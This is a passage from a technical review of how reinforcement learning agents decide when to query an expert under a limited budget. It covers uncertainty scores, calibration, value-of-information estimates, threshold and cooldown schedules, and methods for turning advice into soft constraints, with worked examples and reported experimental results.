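Ilhan and colleagues train the second network only on states where the teacher has given advice. The score therefore reflects whether the agent has had advice about similar states, and practising without advice doesn't lower it. An agent using this score can discover the mistake in state D, but may also ask about C, where it is right. They also update the network on one state at a time, which keeps it from settling completely, so the agent may ask about old states again. In a grid world and small versions of five Atari games, the method matched the best existing methods under normal conditions and did significantly better in situations where they tend to fail.

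Another option is to measure the distance to known states. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, do this for robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They compare the policy's internal representation of a situation with its representations of the training demonstrations. With a single known situation at distance d, the score is approximately

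u = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly familiarity fades. The score is 0 at the known situation, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and almost 1 at 3ℓ. With many known situations, a matrix calculation accounts for the overlap between them. The score depends on the representation, so if the policy represents two different situations in the same way, experience of one makes the other look familiar too.

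### Separating ignorance from chance

A distributional learner estimates the whole range of possible returns for an action, usually as a set of quantiles. An ensemble of such learners can measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. Suppose that two heads each predict four equally likely returns for an action, 0, 4, 8 and 12 for one head and 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the other. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) gives a formula that splits the variance of all eight numbers, which is 12.75, into two parts:

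- The epistemic part is the variance between the heads at each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. Here it is (1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/4 = 1.5.
- The aleatoric part is the variance of the averaged distribution, whose quantiles are 1, 4, 7 and 10. Here it is 11.25.

In this example, most of the uncertainty would remain even if the heads agreed completely.

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* tests two other epistemic scores. One is the Wasserstein distance, the average gap between two heads' quantiles:

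W(h, h′) = (1/N) · Σ |Zᵢ(h) − Zᵢ(h′)|

where Zᵢ(h) is the i-th of the N quantiles that head h predicts. In the example it is (2 + 0 + 2 + 4)/4 = 2. The score for a state averages this distance over all pairs of heads and all actions.

The other score uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return in the worst fraction α of cases:

U(s) = (1/|A|) · Σ Var[CVaR₁(s, a), …, CVaR_h(s, a)]

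With α = 0.5, the CVaR is 2 for one head and 3 for the other, so the variance of the two values is 0.25. The heads differ most in their best outcome (12 versus 8), which affects the Wasserstein distance but not the CVaR score. Ignoring the best outcomes suits driving, where the expert is there mainly to prevent crashes. CVaR led to slightly more successful drives in most settings, but the differences were within the variation between runs.

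To measure aleatoric uncertainty, the driving system averages the heads' quantiles and takes the variance of the worst fraction α. It does this only for the action the car is about to take. In the example, the lower two averaged quantiles are 1 and 4, so the variance is 2.25. If every crash has the same low return and the chance of a crash is greater than α, the whole tail consists of crashes and the variance is zero. Also checking whether the CVaR is low would catch this case.

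Ensembles of distributions take a lot of compute, but lighter alternatives are emerging. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) reports that a single model can perform about as well as a large ensemble with far less compute. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) identifies practical difficulties that still remain, both in representing epistemic uncertainty with deep networks and in propagating it through the value function.

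### How the measures compare in experiments

Nuttall compared dropout, an ensemble and a variance network on four standard control tasks, with a trained program as the teacher and a budget of 2,000 pieces of advice. The table shows the total reward from evaluations during training, averaged over 15 runs. Higher (less negative) values are better.

| Task | No advice | Dropout | Ensemble | Variance network |
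|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1,166 | 1,212 | 1,254 | 1,463 |
| Acrobot | −15,176 | −13,959 | −12,857 | −11,154 |
| Mountain Car | −11,712 | −11,506 | −10,818 | −10,906 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,135 | 1,858 | 1,992 | 1,967 |

The variance network was significantly better than the ensemble on Cartpole and Acrobot, and about equal to it on the other two tasks. Dropout performed worst on all four tasks.

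These results partly reflect the choice of cut-off, because all three agents queried the expert when their score rose above the same fixed number, although the scores have very different scales. By episode 30 on Cartpole, the dropout agent had used its whole budget, the variance network had made 262 queries and the ensemble about one. Dropout's score kept rising even after the agent had mastered the task, probably because Q-values grow as the pole stays up for longer, and the effect of dropping units grows with them. When Nuttall let the cut-off adapt to each score, the variance network had the highest total on all four tasks, and dropout overtook the ensemble on Lunar Lander.

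The variance network's strong performance is surprising because it measures randomness, which affects only the starting position in Cartpole, Acrobot and Mountain Car. Its output probably reflected errors in the learner's own changing targets, which are closer to epistemic uncertainty.

Dropout also showed little advantage over simply taking advice from the start until the budget runs out. Sahir and colleagues compared the two approaches over ten runs on each of five Atari games, and the overall scores were close, at 3,739 and 3,740 in Seaquest and 820 and 819 in Enduro. Their agent asked whenever its uncertainty was in the top 30% of recent values, which may be too loose a rule to test the measure well.

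Keller and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence. They tested nine scores on SmolVLA, a small robot policy, in ten simulated household tasks. For each score, they calculated the rank correlation between the policy's average uncertainty on a task and how often it failed there. The correlations were 0.77 and 0.75 for the two distance scores, and 0.75 for the best score from a pair of separately trained policies. Three entropy-type scores had correlations of only 0.43, −0.09 and −0.14. The distance scores also took much less computing time. The faster one needed 0.8 minutes of GPU time to assess 500 starting situations, compared with 38.8 for the pair of policies.

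Counting the training demonstrations for each task gave a correlation of 0.82, higher than any of the nine scores gave. The successful scores had mostly identified which tasks the training data covered. A reinforcement learner with one task needs to know where it will fail within that task, and the scores were much weaker at predicting this. Given one failed and one successful start, the best score ranked the failed one as more uncertain 61% of the time and the pair of policies did so 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was partly because the policy often succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next from the same start, which no score could predict. When the researchers deliberately changed the images, instructions or robot state, the figures rose to 79% and 75%.

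The scores were still useful for choosing what to learn next. After 75 requests for demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 65.7% of attempts when it used the faster distance score, 61.9% with the pair of policies and 54.7% with random requests. Three training runs are too few to tell which of the two guided methods is better. The distance score drops once a demonstration is in the training data, so the policy never requested the same one twice, while only 46 of the 75 random requests produced a new demonstration.

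SmolVLA learns by imitation, and the entropy scores in this study describe its movements and language outputs, so their failure is not direct evidence against using entropy over Q-values. The underlying objection still applies, though, because a single model's entropy measures the spread of that model's predictions, not how many other models would fit the same data.

### Calibration

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its size matches the actual errors. For example, 90% intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. Nuttall first tested this on 2,000 points scattered around a straight line, using an error measure that is zero for perfect calibration. The variance network scored 0.003, dropout 2.71 and the ensemble 5.35. The ensemble's score is weak evidence about its ability to detect ignorance, because with 2,000 points its members should predict nearly the same line, and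 they cannot represent the scatter around it.

None of the three methods was well calibrated for Q-values, and most of the estimates were too confident. Nuttall compared them with the returns from 100 trial runs from the start state, so the test gives little information about other states. Calibration also had no clear link to how well the agents learned. On Lunar Lander, the ensemble's calibration error was 1.11 and the variance network's was 5.66, yet the two agents learned about equally well with the fixed cut-off.

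This makes sense if the agent only has to rank states, because multiplying every uncertainty score by ten would ruin the calibration but leave the order unchanged. Calibration matters more when the agent compares its uncertainty with a fixed cut-off or weighs it against using up a query. Conformal calibration, which sets cut-offs from past errors, has so far been more common in imitation learning.

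### Uncertainty is not the value of an answer

Even a perfect measure of uncertainty would not always lead to the best question. Suppose that in one state an agent has no idea which of two actions is better, but knows that one is worth 10 and the other 9.9. An answer raises its expected return from 9.95 to 10, a gain of 0.05. In another state, the agent is 90% sure which action is worth 10 and which is worth 0. An answer there raises its expected return from 9 to 10, a gain 20 times as large, although the agent is much less uncertain. Asking about the first state makes sense only if the agent visits it more than 20 times as often.

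The heads of an ensemble can provide a rough estimate of this gain:

gain(s) = average over heads of [max Q(s, a)] − max over actions of [average Q(s, a)]

The calculation is the same as for the self-driving car that was unsure about its passenger, with heads in place of passengers. It assumes that one of the heads is right, with each equally likely, and that the expert names the best action. In state B, every head's best action is worth 2, but both actions average 1 across the heads, so the gain is 1. The gain is zero for the tie in A. It is also zero when half the heads estimate (5, 1) and half (9, 5), because the answer would not change what the agent does. The calculation needs no extra training, but it ignores how often the agent visits the state and what the agent might learn about other states from the answer.

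*Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) scores each question by how much the answer is expected to improve the agent's policy. The agent has a correct model of how the world works but isn't told which of many possible reward functions the operator has in mind. For each possible answer, it updates its beliefs, finds the best new policy and calculates how much better that policy is than its current one, starting from its current state. It then averages over the possible answers. The paper compares this method with asking about the state where the operator's choice is most uncertain, using a grid of 441 cells with up to two goals or puddles.

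The value calculation gave the better first question at all four discount factors tested. At a discount factor of 0.2, when only the next few steps matter, asking about the most uncertain state was no better than asking at random, because that state was often too far away to matter. But at 0.99, the uncertainty rule did better after four and five questions. The value calculation evaluates one question at a time, and the best single question does not always belong to the best set of five. The value calculation also takes far more computation, since the agent has to plan again for every possible answer to every possible question.

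Studies of agents that ask about rewards make the same distinction. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that an agent should never ask about the reward of a state it can't avoid, however uncertain that reward is, because the answer can't change its route. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise observes that the most helpful questions for finding a good policy may not be those that reduce uncertainty evenly. Questions about actions are a little different, since an agent may need to know what to do in a state it can't avoid.

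A learner's own Q-values are a poor guide to how much a choice of action matters. A small gap between a beginner's Q-values may mean only that it has learned little, so it made sense for Clouse's learner to ask for help where the gap was small. Once a teacher is trained, a small gap in its Q-values means that the choice hardly matters, so it also made sense for Torrey and Taylor's teacher to give advice where its own gap was large.

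The agent also has to consider alternatives to asking. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an assistant takes the expected benefit of a question, subtracts penalties for asking and answering it, and compares the result with what it would gain by acting and letting the user correct mistakes. If mistakes do little harm and the user is watching, acting may be better.

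An answer is valuable only if the expert knows better than the agent. Keller and colleagues tested this by handing altered situations to a stronger policy. When the camera on the robot's wrist went black, the stronger policy succeeded in 50% of attempts, compared with 0% for the original policy. When something hid the target object, the stronger policy did 9 percentage points worse than the original. Slight image noise made situations look unfamiliar but did no measurable harm, so the stronger policy had nothing to fix.

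Estimates of a question's value have the same weakness as estimates of uncertainty when the agent is confidently wrong. In state D, all the heads agree on the wrong action, so the estimated gain is zero even though a correct answer would improve the policy. To find such mistakes, an agent has to use some of its questions on states where both estimates are low.

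## Choosing the states and spreading the budget over training

An agent can use an uncertainty score to identify states where it might query the expert. With a fixed budget, it also has to decide whether to use a query now or save it for a later state where it needs the answer more.

Suppose the agent has one question left, and in each new state the gain from asking is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In the final state, it should ask regardless of the gain, which is 0.5 on average. One state earlier, it should ask only if the gain is above 0.5, the average gain from waiting. With ten states still to come, it should ask only if the gain is above 0.86. This threshold falls as fewer states remain, and a larger budget lowers it throughout.

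Training complicates this, because an early answer is useful for longer. If an answer prevents a mistake that the agent would otherwise make once every 100 steps, it prevents 90 mistakes when the agent gets it at step 1,000 of 10,000, but only 10 at step 9,000. However, early in training, the agent is uncertain about nearly everything, including much that it would soon learn from its own rewards.

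In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), a teacher learns when to give advice. It withholds advice when the state isn't critical, given the remaining budget and the student's progress, or when it doesn't know what to do there. Learning this rule takes practice, so the method probably suits a program that trains many students better than a person who will answer five questions. Most agents use a simpler method. They either rank the states of a finished rollout and ask about the worst, or decide at each state whether to ask by comparing their uncertainty with a threshold.

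### Ranking the states of a finished rollout

Golivand and colleagues rank states by the entropy of the agent's policy. After each round of training, the agent plays evaluation episodes and asks the expert about the state with the highest entropy.

Ranking keeps the number of questions exact, and the expert can answer from a recording at a convenient time. But the answer comes too late to help in the episode that prompted it, and the agent can ask only about states its current policy reaches, so if the kangaroo never gets past the first ladder, the agent cannot ask about the second.

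Ranking the states determines which ones the agent asks the expert about, but not when it asks. Golivand and colleagues' agent asks one question after every round until its budget runs out, so it uses up a budget of three in the first three rounds, while its Q-values are still crude. With five questions and 50 rounds, an agent could instead ask after every tenth round, or after rounds 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 to get more of the answers early.

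With a small budget, the accuracy of the top of the ranking also matters a great deal, because the agent can ask about only those states. Singi and colleagues compared the states where their agent estimated the highest variance of return with those where simulation showed it was highest. In two of three grid worlds, four of the agent's top five states were correct. In the third, six of the top ten were correct but only one of the top five, so asking about the top five would have wasted four questions.

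### Fixed thresholds

With a threshold, the agent can ask while the answer can still change what happens next. RCMP, the ensemble method that Da Silva and colleagues introduced, uses a fixed threshold. At every step, the agent takes the expert's action if the variance between the ensemble's heads is above the threshold and some budget remains. The threshold was 0.11 in a grid world and 0.1 in the Atari game Pong.

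In the grid world, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Whenever it was next to a hole, it had a 25% chance of falling in, regardless of its action. The expert followed an optimal policy, and once the agent asked for help, the agent followed the expert until the episode ended. The agent could take at most 700 advised steps in total over 1,000 episodes.

Da Silva and colleagues compared RCMP with learning alone, with advice at random moments and with importance advising, the rule that Torrey and Taylor's teacher used. Importance advising scores a state by the gap between the expert's highest and lowest Q-values:

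I(s) = max Q_E(s, a) − min Q_E(s, a)

Here Q_E(s, a) is the expert's Q-value for action a. The expert gives advice when the gap is large, because a wrong choice would then greatly reduce the expected return. This method requires an expert with Q-values, which rules out people and many programs. The expert must also watch every step, and Amir, Kamar and colleagues point out in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* that human teachers may not be able to do that.

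The gap also doesn't reflect what the student has already learned. If the expert's Q-values are 10, 9 and −50, the state scores 60, even if the student already avoids the third action and the choice between the other two hardly matters.

Over 200 runs in the grid world, RCMP and importance advising tied for the best performance. Importance advising and random advice both used all 700 steps of advice, while RCMP used fewer because it stopped requesting advice once its heads agreed closely enough. In Pong, with a trained program as the expert, RCMP scored higher than every alternative over 20 runs and again used less advice. Its lead over learning alone appeared only after about one million of the three million training steps. The size of the lead is uncertain because the Pong results have 60% confidence intervals, and the usual 95% intervals would be more than twice as wide.

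Choosing the threshold is the hard part. After training, a builder can try a range of thresholds on the policy and plot the return against the number of expert calls, as Singi and colleagues did. During training, however, each answer changes the policy and therefore the later scores. A threshold that is too high blocks useful questions, and one that is too low uses up the budget. The same threshold can be too high for one uncertainty measure and too low for another, as in Nuttall's Cartpole experiment.

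### Percentile thresholds and the budget

A percentile threshold avoids the problem of scale by comparing the current score with recent ones. The agent keeps a rolling buffer of, say, its last 1,000 scores and queries the expert if the new score is higher than a given percentage of them.

The percentage has to fit the budget. With 10,000 training steps and 50 questions, a trigger at the 95th percentile fires on 5% of steps, or about 500 times. The budget is empty near step 1,000, and the agent has no help for the remaining 9,000 steps. To last, the trigger should fire on 50/10,000 = 0.5% of steps, which means setting it at the 99.5th percentile. In general:

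percentile = 100 × (1 − questions left / steps left)

The buffer must be long enough for such a strict threshold. If scores come in random order, the chance that a new score beats all of the previous n is 1/(n + 1). With a buffer of 100 scores, an agent that asks only when the new score beats them all will still ask on about 1% of steps, and 50 questions will run out about halfway through training. To ask on only 0.5% of steps, the agent needs a buffer of at least 199 scores.

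This arithmetic assumes that scores don't drift, but in training they do. Suppose they are normally distributed around an average that falls by one standard deviation every 1,000 steps, and the buffer holds the last 1,000 scores. The buffered scores are then generally higher than current ones, so the 99.5th-percentile trigger fires about 7 times in 10,000 steps instead of 50. If the average rises at the same rate, the trigger fires on about 1.5% of steps and the budget runs out near step 3,400. Scores can rise even when the agent is doing well, as Nuttall's dropout scores did on Cartpole.

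An agent can correct for drift by recalculating the percentile as it goes. If it reaches step 5,000 with 45 questions left, the formula gives 99.1, and with five left it gives 99.9. The correction keeps the questions on schedule, but it can't account for a difficult part of the task that the agent hasn't reached yet.

Unlike a fixed threshold, a percentile threshold also keeps the agent querying the expert after it has mastered the task, because some states are always in the top 0.5%. Requiring a minimum score as well would prevent this, but the builder would then have to choose a fixed number after all.

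### A moving threshold in practice

The agent in *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* asks when its uncertainty is among the highest of its recent steps, and then receives five consecutive expert actions. The researchers tuned the share of steps that counted as "highest" and settled on 10% or 30% in most cases. (Their pseudocode doesn't specify the order in which it sorts the scores. With the opposite order, the agent would ask on 70% to 90% of steps.)

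They tested it on four control tasks, using partly trained programs as the experts. The experts' average scores fell short of the target on every task, so an agent had to outperform its expert to succeed. The table shows the median number of training steps (in thousands) agents needed to reach the target over 20 runs. One version measured uncertainty with an ensemble and the other with learned noise.

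| Task and measure | No advice | Asking from the start | Asking at random | Asking when uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole, ensemble | 8 | 8 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Acrobot, ensemble | 57 | 45 | 31 | 25 |
| Mountain Car, ensemble | 210 | 170 | 100 | 85 |
| Lunar Lander, ensemble | 260 | 310 | 217.5 | 205 |
| Cart-Pole, noise | 13 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Acrobot, noise | 114 | 73 | 55 | 8 |
| Mountain Car, noise | 190 | 295 | 170 | 230 |
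| Lunar Lander, noise | 355 | 500 | 160 | 47.5 |

With the ensemble, most of the improvement over asking from the start came from spreading the questions out rather than from choosing uncertain states. On Mountain Car, for example, asking at random times saved 70,000 steps, and asking in uncertain states saved another 15,000. With learned noise, asking in uncertain states made a large difference on Acrobot and Lunar Lander, but on Mountain Car the agent learned more slowly than it did without advice.

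Timing does not easily explain the Acrobot result. The budget was 100 and the trigger was set at 30%. If the agent's uncertainty scores had come in random order, it would have used up the budget within about 750 of its 200,000 training steps, whether the budget counted questions or advised steps. It could have saved much of the budget for later only if its uncertainty was falling most of the time.

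In seven of the eight comparisons, agents that asked for help during training also learned faster than agents that pre-trained on the same number of demonstrated steps. On Lunar Lander, the active agent learned almost as well from a consistently mediocre expert as from a perfect one. It did much worse with an expert that was perfect except for making random moves 40% of the time.

### Cooldowns and longer stretches of advice

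Uncertain states tend to come one after another, so a trigger that has just fired is likely to fire again on the next step. A cooldown prevents this by blocking new questions for a set number of steps. It can also keep a loose trigger from using up the budget early. With a trigger that fires on 5% of steps, the agent waits 20 steps for each question on average, so adding a cooldown of 180 steps makes 50 questions last for all 10,000 steps. With a cooldown of 10 steps, they would run out around step 1,500. However, the agent can't ask during a cooldown, even if it runs into serious trouble.

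Some agents also follow the expert for several steps after each request. One step of advice in the middle of a lane change doesn't show a driving agent how to finish the maneuver. Ilhan and colleagues found that advice given at random times failed in a grid world where success required a long sequence of correct actions, because the student couldn't follow its teacher consistently.

In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues tested both ideas in the driving simulator CARLA, where cars had to cross junctions without traffic lights or signs. The expert was the simulator's traffic program, which knows the position of every vehicle. The agent had separate percentile triggers for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and two triggers use up a budget faster than one. If each fires independently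 on 5% of steps, at least one fires on 9.75%.

The table shows the share of successful drives at junctions outside the training set, with standard deviations. Traffic density is the number of vehicles as a fraction of the maximum. The "budget" is the share of training steps during which the agent may take advice, not the number of questions it may ask.

| Steps of advice, then cooldown | Budget | Success at density 0.75 | Success at density 1.0 |
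|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | None | 0.670 ± 0.054 | 0.553 ± 0.065 |
| 1, then 1 | 50% | 0.673 ± 0.043 | 0.527 ± 0.056 |
| 5, then 5 | 25% | 0.694 ± 0.053 | 0.577 ± 0.086 |
| 5, then 5 | 50% | 0.735 ± 0.048 | 0.607 ± 0.027 |
| 5, then 5 | 75% | 0.642 ± 0.038 | 0.471 ± 0.038 |
| 10, then 20 | 50% | 0.659 ± 0.073 | 0.534 ± 0.075 |

One-step advice made almost no difference, while five steps of advice followed by five of cooldown raised success by 6.5 percentage points at density 0.75. However, each result, with or without advice, comes from only three training runs, and the researchers evaluated each trained agent three times. Repeating the tests shows how much luck affects a drive but gives little information about how another training run would turn out. If each training run counts as one observation, the gap is about 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large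 in roughly one comparison in five. The researchers also used these same tests to pick the five-and-five schedule as the best of five, which tends to exaggerate its advantage.

The evidence that too much advice does harm is stronger. Raising the budget from 50% to 75% cut the success rate by 9 percentage points at density 0.75 and by almost 14 at density 1.0. These drops are about 2.6 and 5 standard errors. The difference between budgets of 25% and 50% is only about one standard error at density 0.75, so three runs are too few to tell which is better.

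The schedules also differ in how much advice the agent takes. If a trigger fires on 10% of the steps where the agent may ask, an agent takes advice on about 9% of steps under the one-and-one schedule and about 26% under the five-and-five schedule. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more advice rather than longer stretches of it.

Abouelazm and colleagues also let the agent take back control early. The agent uses its heads' estimates of the return in bad outcomes to calculate the probability that its own action is better than the expert's. It stops following the expert when this probability exceeds λ · ρᵗ, where λ is the initial threshold, ρ is a number below 1 and t is the number of steps of advice so far. With λ and ρ both at 0.9, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.81 after one step and 0.73 after two, so an agent that calculates a probability of 0.76 would take over after two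 steps. In the density 0.75 tests, this rule raised success from 0.642 to 0.721 with the 75% budget, but lowered it from 0.735 to 0.714 with the 50% budget. The rule seems to help mainly when the agent would otherwise rely on the expert too much.

Ilhan and colleagues saw a similar effect in their grid world. When they increased the budget to 50,000, performance collapsed because students hardly practised their own policies. The students that took all their advice at the start suffered most. Students that asked in unfamiliar states improved, even though they used more advice than those that relied on uncertainty, so the amount of advice was not the only factor.

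### Asking where an answer is likely to help

An agent can also base its decision on the expected benefit of an answer. The gate in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* does this before each call to a language model:

1. The agent predicts the replies it might get, including an unusable one.
2. It works out what it would do after each reply, which may mean rejecting the advice.
3. It averages the gains over not asking.
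4. It subtracts a margin for error and asks only if the rest is at least the price of a call.

Suppose a reply has a 60% chance of improving the return by 0.10 and a 40% chance of changing nothing. The expected gain is 0.06. With a margin of 0.02, the agent would make the call if the penalty for it were 0.03, but not if it were 0.05.

The researchers tested the gate over 20 runs on a task in BabyAI, a simulated grid world where the agent has to walk to an object. With the smaller of two language models as the adviser, agents that never asked had an average return of 0.093. Asking at every step took about 3,400 calls and lowered the return to 0.056, because the adviser was often wrong. Agents using an uncertainty threshold made 557 calls and had a return of 0.087, while those using the gate made 75 calls and had a return of 0.122.

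The gate's advantage came mostly from making fewer calls. When other rules made the same number of calls, the gate beat random timing by 0.019 ± 0.018 with the smaller adviser, but by only 0.003 ± 0.017 with the larger one. It had no significant advantage over using the calls early. On a second task, where advice didn't help, the gate still made about 60 calls. It used a sensible amount of advice on the first task, but there is little evidence that it chose the right states for it.

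The researchers could directly control how many calls the agent made to the expert by changing the penalty for each call. On the first task, the agent made 4.16 calls per episode with no penalty, 0.56 with a penalty of 0.01 and none with a penalty of 0.05. If a builder can rerun training with a program as the expert, adjusting the penalty may be easier than finding the right percentile.

Even an important question is wasted if the expert can't answer it. *When and What to Teach* addresses this for agents that operate websites. A small language model attempts each task, and when it fails, it can call a larger model to demonstrate a solution. The larger model often fails too. A gate looks up the most similar past failures and estimates the chance that the teacher can solve the current one:

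p = Σ wᵢ · yᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/κ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if the teacher solved past task i and 0 if it didn't, dᵢ is the distance between the two task descriptions, and κ sets how quickly a past task's weight falls with distance. With κ = 0.16, past tasks at distances of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 have weights of 1, 0.54 and 0.29. If the teacher solved only the task at distance 0.1, p is 0.29, just below the 0.30 threshold for one of the paper's two benchmarks, so the agent doesn't ask. If the weights add up to less than 0.5, the agent asks regardless of p because there is too little evidence.

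The gate and a method for trimming the demonstrations together reduced teacher calls by 22.6% on average, but the small model succeeded less often in three of the four comparisons. Under the two training methods, its successes went from 37.5 to 40.5 and from 44.5 to 40.5 out of 125 on one benchmark, and from 41 to 39 and from 50 to 46 out of 150 on the other.

A replay of 111 recorded failures, 40 of which the teacher could solve, tested the gate's choices in isolation. The gate needed 45 calls to find 20 solvable failures, compared with 56.6 for random order. The gain is useful but modest, and it depends on a record of past answers, so an agent with a budget of five questions would run out before it learned what its expert can't answer.

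### One question for many similar states

The highest-scoring states in a rollout are often nearly identical. In Seaquest, the top five may be consecutive frames in which the oxygen is almost gone, and asking about each would use up a budget of five queries on a single piece of advice. Golivand and colleagues reduce this risk by asking one question per round and training on the answer before ranking again. The agent can also skip any state that already meets the condition of stored advice, unless it has reason to think the condition is too broad.

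If the expert is available for only one session, the agent has to choose several questions at once. Suppose it can ask three questions about a rollout that contains 10 low-oxygen states (uncertainty 0.9 each), 3 states near the surface (0.8 each) and 30 states near divers (0.6 each). The three most uncertain states are all low-oxygen states. If one answer covers a whole group, asking about those three covers only 10 states, while asking one question per group covers all 43.

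The agent should start with the group that has the highest total uncertainty. The totals are 9 for low oxygen, 2.4 for the surface and 18 for the divers, so an agent with only one question should ask about the divers, even though it is less uncertain in each of those states. An agent that describes states by predicates can group states that share the relevant predicates. An agent that works from pixels can group states that are close together in its network's internal representation, but this may combine states that need different actions.

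The agent may also need to reuse an old answer instead of asking a new question. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, note that in a noisy environment, a student may not master an advised action by performing it once, because the action may turn out badly by chance and leave the student as unsure as before. Their student agents choose between exploring, asking and reusing earlier advice, and they significantly outperformed students that could not reuse advice.

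## Turning answers into soft constraints

An agent can follow an expert's advice when it picks an action, raise the Q-value of the advised action, receive a penalty for ignoring the advice or extra reward for following it, or store the advised action and its outcome as data. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) reviews a classification of such methods into decision biasing, policy shaping, value shaping and reward shaping. The methods differ in how strictly they require the agent to follow advice, and therefore in how much harm a wrong answer can do.

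One small case is enough to test each method. Suppose a state has two actions, one worth 0 and the other worth 1, the episode ends after either, and the expert advises the one worth 0. If the advice is a soft constraint, an agent that has tried both actions often enough should come to prefer the one worth 1.

### Following advice some of the time

Probabilistic policy reuse affects only which action the agent takes, without changing the Q-values. Fernández and Veloso (2006), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, designed it for an agent that already has a policy for a similar task. At each step, the agent follows the old policy with probability ψ and otherwise uses the policy it is learning. In their experiments, ψ started each episode at 1 and shrank by 5% per step, falling to just under half by step 15 and about 8% by step 50.

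They tested this in a simulated office of 24 by 21 cells. When the old policy's goal was in the same room as the new one, average discounted reward exceeded 0.15 within 100 episodes. With old policies for very different goals, it stayed below 0.05, worse than learning from scratch. A poor guide therefore wastes a lot of practice even if it never directly changes the Q-values.

The method needs an off-policy learner, which can learn about its own policy from actions that another policy chose. Q-learning is off-policy because its update uses the best next action, whatever the agent does next.

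Golivand and colleagues replace the old policy with stored advice. At each step, their agent draws one random number u between 0 and 1:

1. If u is below the exploration rate, the agent takes a random action.
2. Otherwise, if a stored piece of advice applies and u is below the advice rate ρ, it takes the advised action.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest Q-value.

With an exploration rate of 0.1 and an advice rate ρ of 0.6, the agent explores 10% of the time, follows the advice 50% of the time and uses its own policy 40% of the time. The advice share is 50% rather than 60% because a single random draw decides both whether to explore and whether to follow the advice. With two separate draws, the shares would be 10%, 54% and 36%. The shared draw also means that the agent stops following advice as soon as ρ falls to the exploration rate. If ρ starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.01 per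 round, this happens after 50 rounds, not 60.

This rule passes the test on its own. The agent takes the wrong action on 55% of its visits (50% through advice and 5% through exploration) but the better action on the other 45%, so its Q-values approach 0 and 1. Once ρ has fallen far enough, it takes the wrong action only when exploring.

However, the agent also ignores good advice half the time. If climbing a ladder takes five moves and the agent's own policy doesn't yet favour going up, the agent will follow the advice on all five only about 3% of the time. Making the choice to follow or ignore advice once per ladder instead of once per step would raise this to about 50%, ignoring the effect of exploration.

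### Multiplying two policies

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat an answer as evidence about which action is best. The agent multiplies the probabilities it has learned from rewards, π_R, by those it infers from the expert's feedback, π_F, and rescales the result to add up to 1:

π(a|s) ∝ π_R(a|s) · π_F(a|s)

The expert's verdicts are weighted like the button presses in the robot example. If the expert is right 90% of the time, one verdict in favor of an action multiplies its odds against a single alternative by 0.9/0.1 = 9.

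In the test case, an agent with no preference takes the wrong action 90% of the time. Once its experience favours the better action by 99 to 1, the error rate falls to 8%, and at 9,999 to 1 to 0.09%. Advice loses influence as evidence accumulates, so the builder doesn't have to choose a schedule for phasing it out.

This works only if the agent's own probabilities become more certain with experience. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution over each Q-value. A softmax at a fixed temperature can't replace this, because its probabilities depend only on the Q-value estimates, not on how certain they are. With Q-values of 0 and 1 and a temperature of 1, it favours the better action by only 2.7 to 1. One wrong vote outweighs that, so the agent takes the wrong action 77% of the time, however often it has tried both. At a temperature of 0.1, it takes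 the wrong action 0.04% of the time.

The method also treats every vote as independent. Three votes for the same wrong action multiply its odds by 729, although all three may come from one expert's mistaken belief.

Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping with a simulated teacher on tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method on a scale where 0 matches an agent without feedback. When the teacher correctly judged every action, policy shaping scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger, while the best of three rival methods scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher judged only 10% of actions, policy shaping's scores fell to −0.01 and 0.02, so the feedback made no real difference. Each judgment applied to a single state, so a budget of five answers would achieve even less unless each answer covered many states.

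In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, policy shaping still helped, but the competing methods had almost no effect. In those methods, the influence of feedback faded at a rate the researchers had tuned for the small game.

*Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2018) applies the same multiplication to a policy-gradient agent, which adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly according to the returns that follow. Such an agent can reduce the probability of a bad action to practically zero, which makes the product practically zero too. A Q-learner that always explores can't do this. If the advice gives the wrong action a weight of 99%, a Q-learner that explores just 0.1% of the time still takes that action on about 9% of visits. With the same advice, though, the policy-gradient agent learns slowly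 at first, because it has no preference of its own yet and tries the better action only once in 100 visits.

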